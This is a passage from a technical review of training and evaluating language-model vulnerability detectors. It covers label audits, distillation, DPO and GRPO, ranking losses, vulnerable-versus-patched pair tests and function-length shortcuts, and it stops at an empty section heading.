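The most direct way to check a vulnerability label is to attack the code. In *VulValidate* (2026), language-model agents run experiments to try to trigger each supposed vulnerability, adjusting them based on what happens at run time. Of 35,849 labels, the agents confirmed 57%, corrected 19%, and tried but failed to settle 22%. When the researchers scored five existing detectors against the corrected labels, F1 fell for all of them on both BigVul and DiverseVul. The models had not changed, so part of their earlier score must have come from matching faulty labels. Retraining on the corrected labels improved F1 for four of the five detectors on each dataset.

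Cleaner data make the task look much harder. When Ding and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion weights, on BigVul, it reached an F1 of 68% on BigVul but only 3% on PrimeVul. PrimeVul's lower base rate explains little of the drop, because F1 would have fallen only to about 56% if the model had kept its recall and false positive rate. Training on PrimeVul instead of BigVul raised its F1 on PrimeVul to 18%.

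Ding and colleagues then tried to raise the score by giving vulnerable examples up to 40 times the weight of harmless ones in training. They also tried contrastive learning, which pushes the model's internal representations of differently labeled functions apart. The better of two versions of this method raised the F1 of UniXcoder, a small code model, from 21.4% to 24.5%, but its miss rate at a 0.5% false positive rate also rose, from 89.2% to 90.5%. The proportions of the training data mattered as well. After they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a set with three harmless functions for every vulnerable one, they tested it on pairs consisting of a vulnerable function and its patched version. It called both versions harmless in 91% of pairs and judged only 1.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 5.7% when they had instead shown it two examples in the prompt.

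Even a correct label does not help when the cause of the flaw lies outside the function. The first models for VulnLLM-R, a detector discussed below, were trained on PrimeVul as released and performed poorly. The paper attributes this to missing context and wrong labels, even though PrimeVul's labels had done well in the audit. The audit's annotators could read the CVE and the developers' discussions, whereas a model is given only the function.

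### A classification layer or generated text

Once the data are ready, the researcher has to choose whether the model will write its answer as text or give it through an added classification layer. Ouchebara and Dupont tried both with Llama-3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, and trained the text version to write "Vulnerable" or "Safe". In both cases they used LoRA on a copy compressed to four bits per weight, which saves memory. They also tested prompts without any training, and they fully fine-tuned UniXcoder, which has only 125 million weights. In each dataset they discarded harmless functions at random until half of the examples were vulnerable.

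| Method | Average F1 on BigVul | Average F1 on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompt with no examples | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Llama, prompt with six random examples | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Llama, prompt with the six most similar training examples | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Llama, fine-tuned to write a verdict | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Llama, fine-tuned with a classification layer | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| UniXcoder, fully fine-tuned | 0.94 | 0.77 |

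The classification layer gained 0.05 on BigVul and 0.17 on PrimeVul over the written verdicts. Ouchebara and Dupont used the base version of Llama for the classification layer and a version tuned to follow instructions for the written verdicts, so the starting model may account for part of the gain. They also used a single split of the data and gave no margins of error.

On PrimeVul, fine-tuning the model to write verdicts worked less well than showing the original model six similar functions. Prompting without examples did badly on both datasets, mainly because the model called nearly everything vulnerable. On PrimeVul it flagged 91% of the vulnerable functions and 89% of the harmless ones. Adding random examples to the prompt corrected this bias, and examples of the same CWE worked no better.

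The Llama classifier's F1 of 74% on PrimeVul is much higher than the 18% to 21% that Ding and colleagues obtained by training on the same dataset, mostly because the test sets had different proportions of vulnerable functions. The classifier found 69% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged 21% of the harmless ones. At the 2.7% base rate of PrimeVul's full test set, those rates would give a precision of 8% and an F1 of about 15%, so the detectors in the two experiments are of similar quality.

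Ouchebara and Dupont improved their results further with a method they call double fine-tuning. After the main training, they found the six training functions most similar to each test function and trained the model briefly on those six before it scored the test function. Average F1 rose to 0.97 on BigVul and 0.77 on PrimeVul. The method depends on similar functions being available, and these are easier to find in a dataset with many near-copies than for a new project. On PrimeVul, their model only matched UniXcoder, despite being 64 times as large.

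### Training on a stronger model's reasoning

The Llama experiments paired each function with only an answer. In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights to write an analysis before its verdict. They expected that making the model reason about what a program does would reduce its reliance on superficial patterns. They used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the output of stronger ones.

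Nie and colleagues assembled about 13,000 examples in Python, C and C++, split almost evenly between vulnerable and harmless, and submitted each one eight times to two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They kept only analyses that ended in the right verdict, and of those, the shortest. Most examples received no correct answer, even from these much larger models. They therefore studied the typical mistakes and wrote 73 short guides covering 19 CWEs. In the guide for path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder, they instruct the model to check that the program resolves a path to its final form and stays within the allowed directories. Asking the models again with these guides produced about 30% more usable training data. They then removed the guides from the prompts, since the finished detector would have to work without them.

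Long analyses are slow to generate and often repetitive. In a second stage, DeepSeek-R1 shortened its own analyses and those of the other model, and the small model then trained on the summaries. This improved the small model's efficiency by 80% and its accuracy slightly. Its answers averaged 362 tokens.

VulnLLM-R had a higher F1 than both of its teachers in each language, and higher than OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two commercial models from early 2025 that their makers have since replaced. Nie and colleagues also trained a version on the same data without the reasoning, which did worse, especially on CWEs that the training data did not include. Using two teachers worked better than using either one alone, and filtering out wrong answers also helped.

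The test set weakens some of these claims. Three-quarters of its 7,751 examples are Java programs. Nie and colleagues trained on no Java, so they treat the good result on these programs as evidence of generalisation. But all of the Java programs come from Juliet, a synthetic collection whose C and C++ programs were in the training set. A model may transfer patterns specific to one synthetic collection more easily than knowledge of real flaws.

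To examine whole projects, Nie and colleagues connected the model to a tool that retrieves related functions, and trained it further on examples of o3 using that tool. They ran it on five modified open-source projects from a US government competition. It missed more vulnerabilities in the web server Nginx than the commercial models did, but raised the fewest false alarms of the language models tested. In FreeRDP, a remote desktop program, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 of 3,347 functions as vulnerable. In current versions of five popular projects, the system found 15 previously unreported vulnerabilities.

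When they used only patched functions as harmless examples, the model learned shortcuts, because a patched function often differs from the vulnerable one by a single added line. Some patches also did not fully remove the flaw. They solved this by adding ordinary functions that had never been vulnerable. Adding general reasoning examples from mathematics and coding did not help. Neither did a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and receives a numerical reward for each. The model missed far more vulnerabilities after that stage.

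### Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning

In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) tested whether such extra stages can work at all. They started from Qwen3-4B, an open general model with 4 billion weights, and trained it on 15,594 C and C++ examples. Each example contains a function, the functions it calls, and the types and global variables it uses. They kept the newest 1,970 examples for testing.

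For their main score, Li and colleagues have the model examine the vulnerable and the patched version of a function separately. The model gets credit for the pair only if it explains the real cause of the flaw in the old version and does not report that flaw in the new one. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, checks each explanation against the CVE description, the commit message and the diff. Li and colleagues reviewed 400 of its judgments by hand and found one error.

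| Model | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untuned | 7.5% |
| After supervised training on reasoning | 15.0% |
| After supervised training and preference optimisation | 16.9% |
| After supervised training and reinforcement learning | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 21.6% |

The supervised stage resembles the VulnLLM-R recipe. DeepSeek-R1 wrote eight analyses of each example, and Li and colleagues kept the correct ones. This doubled the score.

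Direct preference optimisation (DPO) was the best form of preference optimisation in the tests. The fine-tuned model writes eight answers per example, and a judge sorts them into right and wrong. Training then raises the probability of a right answer relative to a wrong answer to the same question. Ordinary supervised training shows the model only good answers, so the model never learns what separates a good answer from a plausible bad one. DPO added two percentage points. Its weakness is that the answers stay fixed, so as the model improves, it trains on mistakes it no longer makes.

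Reinforcement learning avoids this by generating new answers throughout. Li and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question and each answer's reward becomes a comparison with the others:

```
advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation
```

Suppose the model writes four answers, one correct with a reward of +1 and three wrong with −1. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

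GRPO raised the score from 15.0% to 21.1%, close to that of the much larger teacher model. It also used the most compute of any stage, about 384 GPU hours, compared with 16 for all the supervised and preference runs together. Even the best fine-tuned model judged nearly four in five pairs wrongly, and in 69% of pairs it did not find the target flaw in either version of the code.

Whether GRPO helped depended on the reward. When Li and colleagues rewarded a correct yes-or-no verdict, GRPO made the model worse, because the reward also reinforced correct guesses with faulty reasoning. When they rewarded naming the correct CWE, the model learned to call almost everything safe, since naming the right weakness is much harder than reporting none. Nie and colleagues had seen the same collapse with this kind of reward. Training helped only when the judge checked the explanation itself. The best results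 came from a separate marking scheme for each example, with 40% of the reward for the type of flaw, 20% for its location and 40% for the explanation.

Scores based on verdicts alone can also overstate how often a model finds the real flaw. In a sample of 400 answers from untuned Qwen3-4B, the model correctly called 138 vulnerable functions vulnerable, but only about 15 of those answers identified the actual vulnerability. It named a matching CWE in 16 of the 138, but in nine of those 16 its explanation had nothing to do with the real flaw. It found the right cause in about eight of the other 122.

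The way the teacher model writes its analyses also mattered. Because teachers often fail, some researchers give them the CVE description and the patch and ask for an explanation that leads to the known answer. Li and colleagues found that a model trained on analyses written without this help scored three times as high as one trained on analyses written with it. The latter had learned to mention CVE numbers and flaws that were nowhere in the code, because its teacher had been able to see them.

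Five passes of supervised training through the data gave a better starting point for DPO than one pass, but before GRPO, five passes lowered the final score by 9% compared with three. A heavily trained model gives less varied answers, which leaves GRPO with fewer differences to learn from. Removing the pairs that the model always or never got right also reduced the score, from 18.8% to 16.0%, even though those pairs produce no advantages at first.

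VulnLLM-R had beaten far larger models on its builders' test. Li and colleagues also ran it on their own test set, where it judged 5.1% of pairs correctly, less than the small, untuned Qwen3-4B. They suggest that its builders filtered the training analyses by CWE and so let bad reasoning through. Another possible cause is that the prompts and surrounding code were unlike those in its training.

### When the source of the data gives away the label

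All these methods need harmless functions as well as vulnerable ones, but the largest public collections contain few harmless functions because they are records of known vulnerabilities. Zhao and colleagues designed Cyber-JEV (November 2026) to make such records usable.

The training data came from a pool of 148,462 candidate functions. Any function that shared a project, a CVE, a fixing commit or most of its text with a test function was removed, which left two groups. The reference data, from PrimeVul, DiverseVul and CVEfixes, had 197 vulnerable and 5,026 harmless functions. The other group, from 17 other archives, had 3,357 vulnerable functions and no harmless ones.

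Combining the two groups provides more vulnerable examples, but the resulting model detects vulnerabilities poorly. In the combined data, every function from the archives is vulnerable, so a model can lower its loss by recognising the formatting and naming habits of the archives' projects. Combined training produced an AUROC of 0.602 on the 7,270 test functions, worse than the untuned model, Qwen3.5-4B (0.640), and worse than ranking functions by length. A model trained this way also flagged 94% of the 1,924 harmless functions that Zhao and colleagues had held out from the archives' projects.

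Training only on the reference data, without the archives, substantially raised AUROC, the usual measure, to 0.804. But the model gave the patched version the higher score in 67.2% of the test set's 271 vulnerable-patched pairs, compared with 60.5% for the untuned model. Zhao and colleagues think that the model associates checks on lengths and pointers with risky code. A patch usually adds such a check, so the repaired function looks more dangerous than the vulnerable one.

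### The ranking loss

To supply the missing harmless examples, Zhao and colleagues returned to the original commits. For each vulnerable function they looked up its patched version and up to two other functions in the same file that the fix had not touched. This gave 2,829 groups containing 10,099 functions. They did not ask the model whether each of these functions is vulnerable. They trained it to score the vulnerable function above the rest of its group, with this loss:

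```
loss = log( e^s0 + e^s1 + … + e^sm ) − s0
```

s0 is the score of the vulnerable function, and s1 to sm are the scores of the other members of its group. The loss approaches zero when s0 is far above the other scores. The loss is log 4, or about 1.39, when all the scores in a group of four are equal.

The important property of this formula is that it ignores anything that raises all the scores in a group equally. Suppose that the model has learned to add an amount a to every function from a certain project, so that each score is a + g, where g depends on the function itself. Then:

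```
loss = log( e^(a+g0) + … + e^(a+gm) ) − (a + g0)
     = a + log( e^g0 + … + e^gm ) − a − g0
     = log( e^g0 + … + e^gm ) − g0
```

The amount a has disappeared. An example with invented scores shows the difference from ordinary training, in which each function has its own cross-entropy loss:

| | Original scores | Scores after adding 3 for the project |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable function | 1.0 | 4.0 |
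| Patched version | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| First unchanged function | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Second unchanged function | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Cross-entropy for the vulnerable function alone | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Ranking loss for the group | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the archive contains only the vulnerable function, a model that recognises the project reduces its cross-entropy loss from 0.31 to 0.02 without learning anything about the flaw. The ranking loss stays at 0.95 until the model raises the vulnerable function's score relative to the scores of its patch and neighbours. Raising that score to 3.0, with the others unchanged, would reduce the ranking loss to 0.19.

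The ranking loss is not enough on its own. Because it ignores any amount shared by all the scores in a group, it does not train the model to score functions from different projects on a common scale, and a reviewer needs one ranking for everything. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained on the sum of two terms. The first is cross-entropy on the reference data, with the vulnerable examples weighted so that both labels count equally. The second is the average ranking loss over the groups, multiplied by a weight λ, which they set to 1. They used the archives only in the ranking term. They trained Qwen3.5-4B this way with LoRA, five times from different random starting points, and averaged the five models' scores.

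### What Cyber-JEV gained

| System | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Pairs with the vulnerable version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untuned | 0.640 | 2.2% | 39.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning, reference data and archives | 0.602 | 2.2% | 40.6% |
| Plain fine-tuning, reference data only | 0.804 | 8.7% | 32.8% |
| Jev 1.13, commercial | 0.743 | 2.2% | 50.7% |
| Cyber-JEV | 0.814 | 10.2% | 47.6% |

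Cyber-JEV ranks functions better than Jev. Jev flags 4,031 functions by default. If a team reads the same number from the top of Cyber-JEV's ranking, it finds 306 of the 322 vulnerable functions, or about one for every 13 it reads. Picking that many at random would find about 179. At a 1% false positive rate, Cyber-JEV finds 33 vulnerable functions with 69 false alarms, and Jev finds seven with 58. About one in three of Cyber-JEV's flags is then correct, which a reviewer would welcome, but its list leaves out nine-tenths of the vulnerable functions.

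Most of the gain over the untuned model came from plain fine-tuning on about 5,200 clean examples, which raised AUROC from 0.640 to 0.804. Adding the archives and the ranking loss raised it by another 0.010. With these additions, the model found 33 vulnerable functions at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 28 after plain fine-tuning, but at 5% it found slightly fewer than the plain fine-tuned model.

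The new loss had its main effect on the pairs, where the share in which the vulnerable version scored higher rose from 32.8% to 47.6%. That is still slightly below the 50% expected by chance, though with 271 pairs the difference is not statistically significant. Jev's 50.7% is no better, because it counts ties as half a success and Jev gave both versions the same score in 51 pairs. On two sets of 72 and 309 pairs from TitanVul, Cyber-JEV reached 62.5% and 52.4%. The test itself may explain some of the shortfall. Some of its pairs come from DiverseVul and CVEfixes, which did poorly in the label audit, and if the old version of a function was never vulnerable, there is no reason for a detector to score it higher.

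Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. When the groups held only the vulnerable and patched versions, the pair score rose to 55.7% on the main test and 80.6% on the smaller TitanVul set. With only the unchanged neighbours, it fell to 35.4%. Choosing the "vulnerable" member of each group at random gave 31.7%, so the model learns from the correct labels. The neighbours mainly reduce false alarms on unfamiliar projects. The full method flagged 41.5% of the 1,924 held-out harmless functions, less than half the rate of the naive combination but still far too high for an alert.

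There is a trade-off between ranking examples well overall and judging pairs correctly. Doubling λ raised the pair score to 52.8% and lowered AUROC by 0.026. The variant with the highest AUROC in the whole comparison, 0.825, uses a formula to correct for the source of each example, and it put the vulnerable version first in only 28.4% of pairs. A model can evidently get a high AUROC by recognising the kind of code in which vulnerabilities occur, which looks much the same after the repair.

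A high pair score would not prove that the model detects the flaw either. The patched version is usually longer, and a rule that always called the shorter version vulnerable would be right in 83% of the 271 pairs. The ranking loss cancels what a group shares, but the patch's extra lines differ within the group, so the model can still use them.

Zhao and colleagues propose scoring every function that a commit changes, before and after the change, and treating a rise in the score as a sign that the commit added risk. They have not yet tried this on live commits. On the main test, the score moved in the right direction slightly less than half the time.

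## Checking whether the model learned the flaw or its surroundings

A detector can score well because it recognises flaws or because it recognises the kind of function in which flaws tend to occur. Testing it on the vulnerable and patched versions of the same function can separate these explanations, because the two versions share a purpose and naming style and have nearly the same text. A detector that relies on any of these will label both versions the same way.

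### The vulnerable-patched pair test

Ding and colleagues set out the form of the test that many later researchers use. They matched the vulnerable functions in PrimeVul with their patched versions and kept the 5,480 pairs whose two versions share at least 80% of their text. The detector judges each function separately, so its two verdicts can combine in four ways. These are the results for two models on PrimeVul's test pairs, next to random guessing:

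| Outcome | StarCoder2, fine-tuned on PrimeVul | GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right (flags only the vulnerable version) | 2.3% | 12.9% | 22.7% |
| Both called vulnerable | 8.2% | 54.3% | 26.2% |
| Both called safe | 88.3% | 24.5% | 26.4% |
| Reversed (flags only the patched version) | 1.2% | 8.3% | 24.7% |

Guessing gets more pairs right than either model, but it also reverses about as many pairs as it gets right, so Ding and colleagues were too harsh in concluding that GPT-4 did no better than a random guess. Most detectors give two nearly identical functions the same verdict, so they seldom get a pair right or reverse one. Cichoń and Dmitruk found a statistical link between the two verdicts on a pair in 64 of the 68 sets of results they checked.

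A fairer measure is the net pair score, which is correct pairs minus reversed pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk used it to compare 61 open models, and *VulInstruct* (2025) calls it VP-S. GPT-4 scores 4.6 points and StarCoder2 scores 1.1, while guessing averages zero. Subtracting reversed pairs matters because they usually become more common as the share of correct pairs rises, as Yildiz and colleagues found.

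The net pair score also equals recall minus the false positive rate on patched code. A detector flags the vulnerable version in the pairs it gets right and in the pairs it calls vulnerable twice. It flags the patched version in the pairs it reverses and, again, in the pairs it calls vulnerable twice. Therefore:

```
recall              = both right + both called vulnerable
false positive rate = reversed   + both called vulnerable

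recall − false positive rate = both right − reversed
```

A detector that flags 90% of the vulnerable versions and 90% of the patched ones scores zero, and so does a detector that flags 10% of each. The score measures only how well the detector separates the two versions, regardless of how many it flags.

*TREAT* (2025) uses an easier form of the test, in which the model receives the vulnerable and patched versions together. GPT-4.1 labeled both correctly in 90.8% of pairs, but other models still tended to give both versions the same verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro called both vulnerable in 72.4% of pairs, and Qwen2.5-72B called both safe in 81.3%. GPT-4.1's result is a poor guide to detection because someone looking for an unknown flaw has no patched version to compare.

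Harder tests, such as Li and colleagues' test and *ChainVul* (2026), also check whether the detector's explanation matches the known flaw. *Beyond True or False* examined 2,394 correct verdicts and found that 30.3% were based on wrong reasoning. Even Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned correctly about both versions of the code in fewer than 30% of pairs.

### Unrelated code and patched code

*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of vulnerable and patched functions to examine what fine-tuning adds. Its test framework, TrapEval, merges the C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, DiverseVul and CVEfixes into two datasets with the same 24,747 vulnerable functions. One dataset uses 19,418 patched versions of those functions as its harmless examples, while the other uses 19,418 unrelated functions chosen at random.

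Huang and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset, then tested every model on both datasets. They trained one version of each model to give only a verdict and another to write out its reasoning first. The table shows the results for the verdict-only version of Qwen3-8B.

| Harmless examples in training | Harmless examples in testing | Recall | False positive rate | Recall minus false positive rate | F1 |
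|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated functions | Unrelated functions | 84.4% | 22.8% | 61.6 | 83.7% |
| Unrelated functions | Patched versions | 97.5% | 94.4% | 3.1 | 72.7% |
| Patched versions | Patched versions | 72.4% | 62.5% | 9.9 | 66.1% |
| Patched versions | Unrelated functions | 77.1% | 74.9% | 2.2 | 65.9% |

Qwen3-8B looks useful when it is tested on harmless code unrelated to the vulnerable code. When the harmless code is instead patched versions of the vulnerable functions, it flags 97% of the vulnerable functions and 94% of the patched ones. The other four models behaved similarly, flagging 94% to 95% of the patched functions.

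The model's F1 of 72.7% on pairs is about the same as a program would get by flagging everything. The reported rates imply that 57.2% of the functions in the pair test are vulnerable, so flagging them all gives an F1 of (2 × 0.572) / (1 + 0.572), or 72.8%. On the unrelated code, flagging everything would give an F1 of about 72%, so the model's 83.7% is only 11 points higher.

F1 also ranks the models in the wrong order. The model trained on patched versions separates the two functions in a pair better than the model trained on unrelated functions (9.9 points versus 3.1), but its F1 on pairs is nearly seven points lower because it flags fewer functions.

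The model trained only on patched versions flagged 75% of unrelated harmless functions and 77% of vulnerable ones, so it would be useless for searching a whole project. Nie and colleagues had added ordinary functions to VulnLLM-R's training data for a similar reason.

The 94% figure probably overstates how poorly fine-tuned models handle patches they have never seen. The model trained on unrelated functions found 84% of the vulnerable functions in one test set and 97% in the other, although both sets come from the same pool. Within each dataset, Huang and colleagues kept each commit entirely in either the training or the test data. But if they split the two datasets separately, most vulnerable functions in the pair test had been in this model's training data, and the patched versions were near-copies of functions it had learned to call vulnerable. The models trained and tested on patched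 versions do not have this problem, so their net scores of 5 to 11 points are the better estimate, though still low.

Wrong labels cannot explain scores this low. Even if only half of the functions labeled vulnerable were actually vulnerable, a perfect detector would flag that half and none of the patched versions, scoring about 50. Missing context is a more serious objection, because the security researchers in Risse and colleagues' study could not establish any of the flaws from the function's code alone.

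Vulnerable and patched versions of a function are easier to tell apart when the patch changes more of the code. Huang and colleagues retrained the models on complete pairs and grouped the test pairs by CodeBLEU, a similarity score that combines wording, syntax and data flow. Where the two versions scored above 0.95, Qwen3-8B flagged 47% of the vulnerable versions and 39% of the patched ones. Where they scored between 0.75 and 0.80, it flagged 61% and 33%. The most similar group was also the largest, with 44% of the test functions. The model may be responding to the amount of changed text, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that small differences are harder for anyone to judge, even an expert.

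### Written reasoning and harmless edits

Making the models write out their reasoning greatly reduced false alarms on patched code. For Qwen3-8B trained on unrelated functions, the false positive rate on pairs fell from 94% to 60%. But the model also flagged less of the vulnerable code, with recall falling from 97% to 63%, so the gap between the two rates rose only from 3.1 to 3.7 points. On unrelated code, where the model had done well, the gap shrank from 61.6 to 34.5 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model defaults to calling code safe when it cannot construct a complete argument for a flaw.

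The reasoning models may also have performed worse because of their training examples. GPT-5.4 wrote the analyses in those examples with the correct label, the CWE and the developer's commit message in its prompt. Li and colleagues had found that training on analyses written with this kind of help produces a much weaker detector.

Huang and colleagues used another model, Qwen3.5-plus, to sort the faulty reasoning into eight categories. In one setting, 32% of Qwen2.5-Coder's false alarms involved misreading the order in which code runs, and 18% involved misunderstanding a library function. These errors accounted for only 6% and 5% of the flaws it missed. Missed flaws more often involved a misapplied definition of a weakness or a mistake about concurrent code. Because a single model assigned the categories by reading the detectors' explanations, the categories are weaker evidence of why the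 detectors failed than of what they wrote.

A detector that has learned to recognise a flaw should also keep its verdict when an edit leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. Huang and colleagues tested this with seven such edits:

- renaming the parameters
- renaming the function
- inserting code that can never run
- inserting comments
- adding spaces
- adding line breaks
- adding an unused function

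F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for the models that gave only a verdict. For the models that wrote out their reasoning, it fell by at most about one point and sometimes rose slightly. Risse and Böhme had already found that older, smaller code models were sensitive to such edits.

The reasoning models' stability is less impressive on pairs, because a detector that barely separates the two versions has little accuracy to lose. F1 also doesn't show whether a model flags more or fewer functions after an edit. If it flags more, its F1 can stay the same or even rise while its false alarms increase.

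### Function length as a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but has nothing to do with the flaw. In *Mitigating fix reversal*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) found that function length is one of the strongest shortcuts. In PrimeVul's training set, 0.27% of the shortest fifth of functions are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest fifth, so a model can lower its training loss by giving long functions higher scores. But in 81% of the training pairs, the patched version is longer, and a detector that relies on length will score it as more dangerous than the vulnerable one. Bian and colleagues call this error fix reversal.

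Bian and colleagues give an example from SerenityOS, an open-source operating system, in which a fix added missing length checks to the code that reads ZIP files. CodeBERT, fine-tuned on PrimeVul, did not flag the vulnerable version but did flag the repaired one. They then inserted comments containing no words, the same length as the missing checks, into the vulnerable version. CodeBERT flagged that too, although the comments were the only change.

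In one study, four small code models fine-tuned on PrimeVul gave the vulnerable version of a pair the higher score 42% to 46% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the patch lengthened the function by more than 15%, CodeBERT did so only 26% of the time. Zhao and colleagues had already found the same bias towards giving patched functions the higher score in a much larger model.

To test whether length was the cause, Bian and colleagues chose 133 pairs in which the patched version was longer and padded the vulnerable version with comments taken from harmless functions. They left out comments that mentioned checks, errors or safety. The table gives the share of pairs in which the vulnerable version scored higher.

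| Detector | No padding | Padded to the same length as the patched version | Padded to be longer than the patched version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 12% | 83% | 91% |
| CodeT5 | 19% | 77% | 89% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 22% | 56% | 70% |
| UniXcoder | 28% | 49% | 59% |

With the same padding added to both versions, all four detectors still favoured the patched one, so the ranking came from the difference in length. At equal lengths, CodeBERT and CodeT5 usually ranked the vulnerable version higher, which suggests that they had learned something about the repair that the difference in length had hidden. However, CodeBERT's figure at equal lengths was 51% when the padding was comments written by a language model and 28% when it was comments made only of hyphens, so the content of the padding evidently affects the score as well as its length.

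Function length does not explain everything, because Zhao and colleagues found that their detector without patch training still favoured the patched version in the 51 pairs where the patch did not lengthen the function.

Some detectors process too little of a long function to include the fix. CodeBERT, for example, processes only the first 510 tokens. Among vulnerable functions longer than 4,000 tokens, 79% have a fix that lies entirely beyond that point, so CodeBERT receives the same text for the vulnerable and fixed versions.

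The usual metrics do not reveal any of this. Ranking PrimeVul's test functions by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.813, close to the 0.836 of fine-tuned CodeBERT. Bian and colleagues also trained CodeBERT on three versions of BigVul's training data. With the original data, it ranked the vulnerable version higher in 60% of test pairs. That figure fell to 48% when they removed the patched versions from training, and to 45% when they also strengthened the link between length and vulnerability. F1 was 0.57 in all three cases, so it gave no reason to prefer the first detector.

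### Kernel flaws with their context

*Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) introduces CWE-Trace, a test that supplies the context single functions lack. It contains 417 pairs of vulnerable and patched code from the Linux kernel, covering 74 CWEs. Two reviewers examined the code by hand, removed changes unrelated to security, and kept the other functions and definitions involved in each flaw.

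One of these flaws, CVE-2024-41010, shows why the extra code matters. A field in the kernel recorded only whether something was in use, when it needed to count the users. The function that sets the field looks correct, so a reviewer can find the flaw only by also reading the field's definition, which is in another file.

Zibaeirad and Vieira tested eight untuned models, asking each about every version twice. One prompt asked whether the code was vulnerable, and the other also named the CWE to look for. Declining to answer counted as an error. The most accurate model, CodeLlama, was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was still not well above chance when the models were given all the code involved in flaws that span several functions or files.

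An accuracy near 50% can come from guessing or from giving the same answer every time. To tell these apart, Zibaeirad and Vieira calculated a directional index:

```
directional index = accuracy on vulnerable code − accuracy on safe code
```

A model that labels everything vulnerable gets all the vulnerable code right and all the safe code wrong, so it has 50% accuracy on a balanced test and an index of +100. A model that labels everything safe also has 50% accuracy, but its index is −100. Labeling by coin flip gives an index near zero. The table shows the index for the 314 pairs from before 2025, averaged over the two prompts.

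| Model | Accuracy on vulnerable code | Accuracy on patched code | Overall accuracy | Directional index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, untuned | 97.4% | 2.6% | 50.0% | +94.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, untuned | 6.9% | 92.4% | 49.6% | −85.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 29.0% | 70.4% | 49.7% | −41.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on PrimeVul | 1.8% | 94.1% | 47.9% | −92.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on VDISC | 92.7% | 6.4% | 49.5% | +86.3 |

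By accuracy alone, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1-mini look alike. In practice DeepSeek-R1 would bury a team in alerts, while GPT-4.1-mini would miss nearly every flaw.

Averaging the index over two prompts can also hide a bias. Mistral's average is +11.9, which looks fairly balanced, but it called most code vulnerable when the prompt gave no hint (an index of +77.7) and most code safe when the prompt named a weakness to look for (−53.8). The hint reversed its bias without making it much more accurate.

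### What fine-tuning changed on the kernel pairs

Zibaeirad and Vieira also fine-tuned three base models on five datasets. The best of the 15 resulting detectors had an accuracy of 50.4%, lower than untuned CodeLlama's. As the Llama rows in the table show, training on PrimeVul made the model call nearly everything safe, while training on VDISC, a collection of 1.29 million functions, made it call nearly everything vulnerable. In effect, fine-tuning moved the threshold for raising an alarm without improving the model's ability to tell the two versions apart.

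Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the older pairs from 14% to between 42% and 50%, which is still no better than guessing. Most of the gain came from giving a usable verdict more often. The untuned model gave one only 37% of the time, and the fine-tuned versions did so 80% to 96% of the time.

Zibaeirad and Vieira conclude that each base model has a stable bias that fine-tuning does not correct. Their results for Llama fit this poorly, because fine-tuning moved its index from −41 to either −92 or +86, depending on the dataset. Their results for DeepSeek support it even less. They write that fine-tuning often amplified its tendency to call code vulnerable, but all five fine-tuned versions have a negative index, meaning they tended to call code safe. They also list the untuned model at 7 billion weights and the fine-tuned ones at 32 billion, so the comparison cannot separate the effect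 of training from the effect of size.

Their finding that the detectors cannot separate the pairs is better supported. It holds across three base models and five datasets, and for the 103 pairs from 2025 as well as the older ones. About 60% of the older CVEs appear in at least one of the training datasets, but having seen a flaw's CVE in training did not help. Zibaeirad and Vieira found that a dataset often contains a different function from the one tested, or labels the flaw incorrectly, so a shared CVE number does not mean that the model saw the same vulnerable code. The models also scored near chance on a balanced test of their own training data, which suggests that they had learned little from it.

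Training on the VDISC data, which covers only five classes of weakness, clearly helped within those classes, raising the rate at which models named the exact CWE by 27 to 33 percentage points. But only 15 of the older test samples belong to those classes, so the gain amounts to four or five more correct answers. Outside them, the same models did no better or slightly worse. The rate at which untuned models name the exact CWE is uncertain, because the paper's abstract reports a rate below 1.3% while its results section reports 14.7% for GPT-4.1-mini on the 2025 flaws.

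CWE-Trace covers a narrow set of conditions. Zibaeirad and Vieira fine-tuned only with LoRA and gave the models no worked examples or instructions to reason step by step. They also had each model always give its most likely answer, which they acknowledge may exaggerate its bias. The fine-tuned models were fairly small, and all the code came from the Linux kernel, which is unusually difficult. Larger models or better prompts might distinguish the two members of each pair.

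### Where fine-tuning raised pair scores

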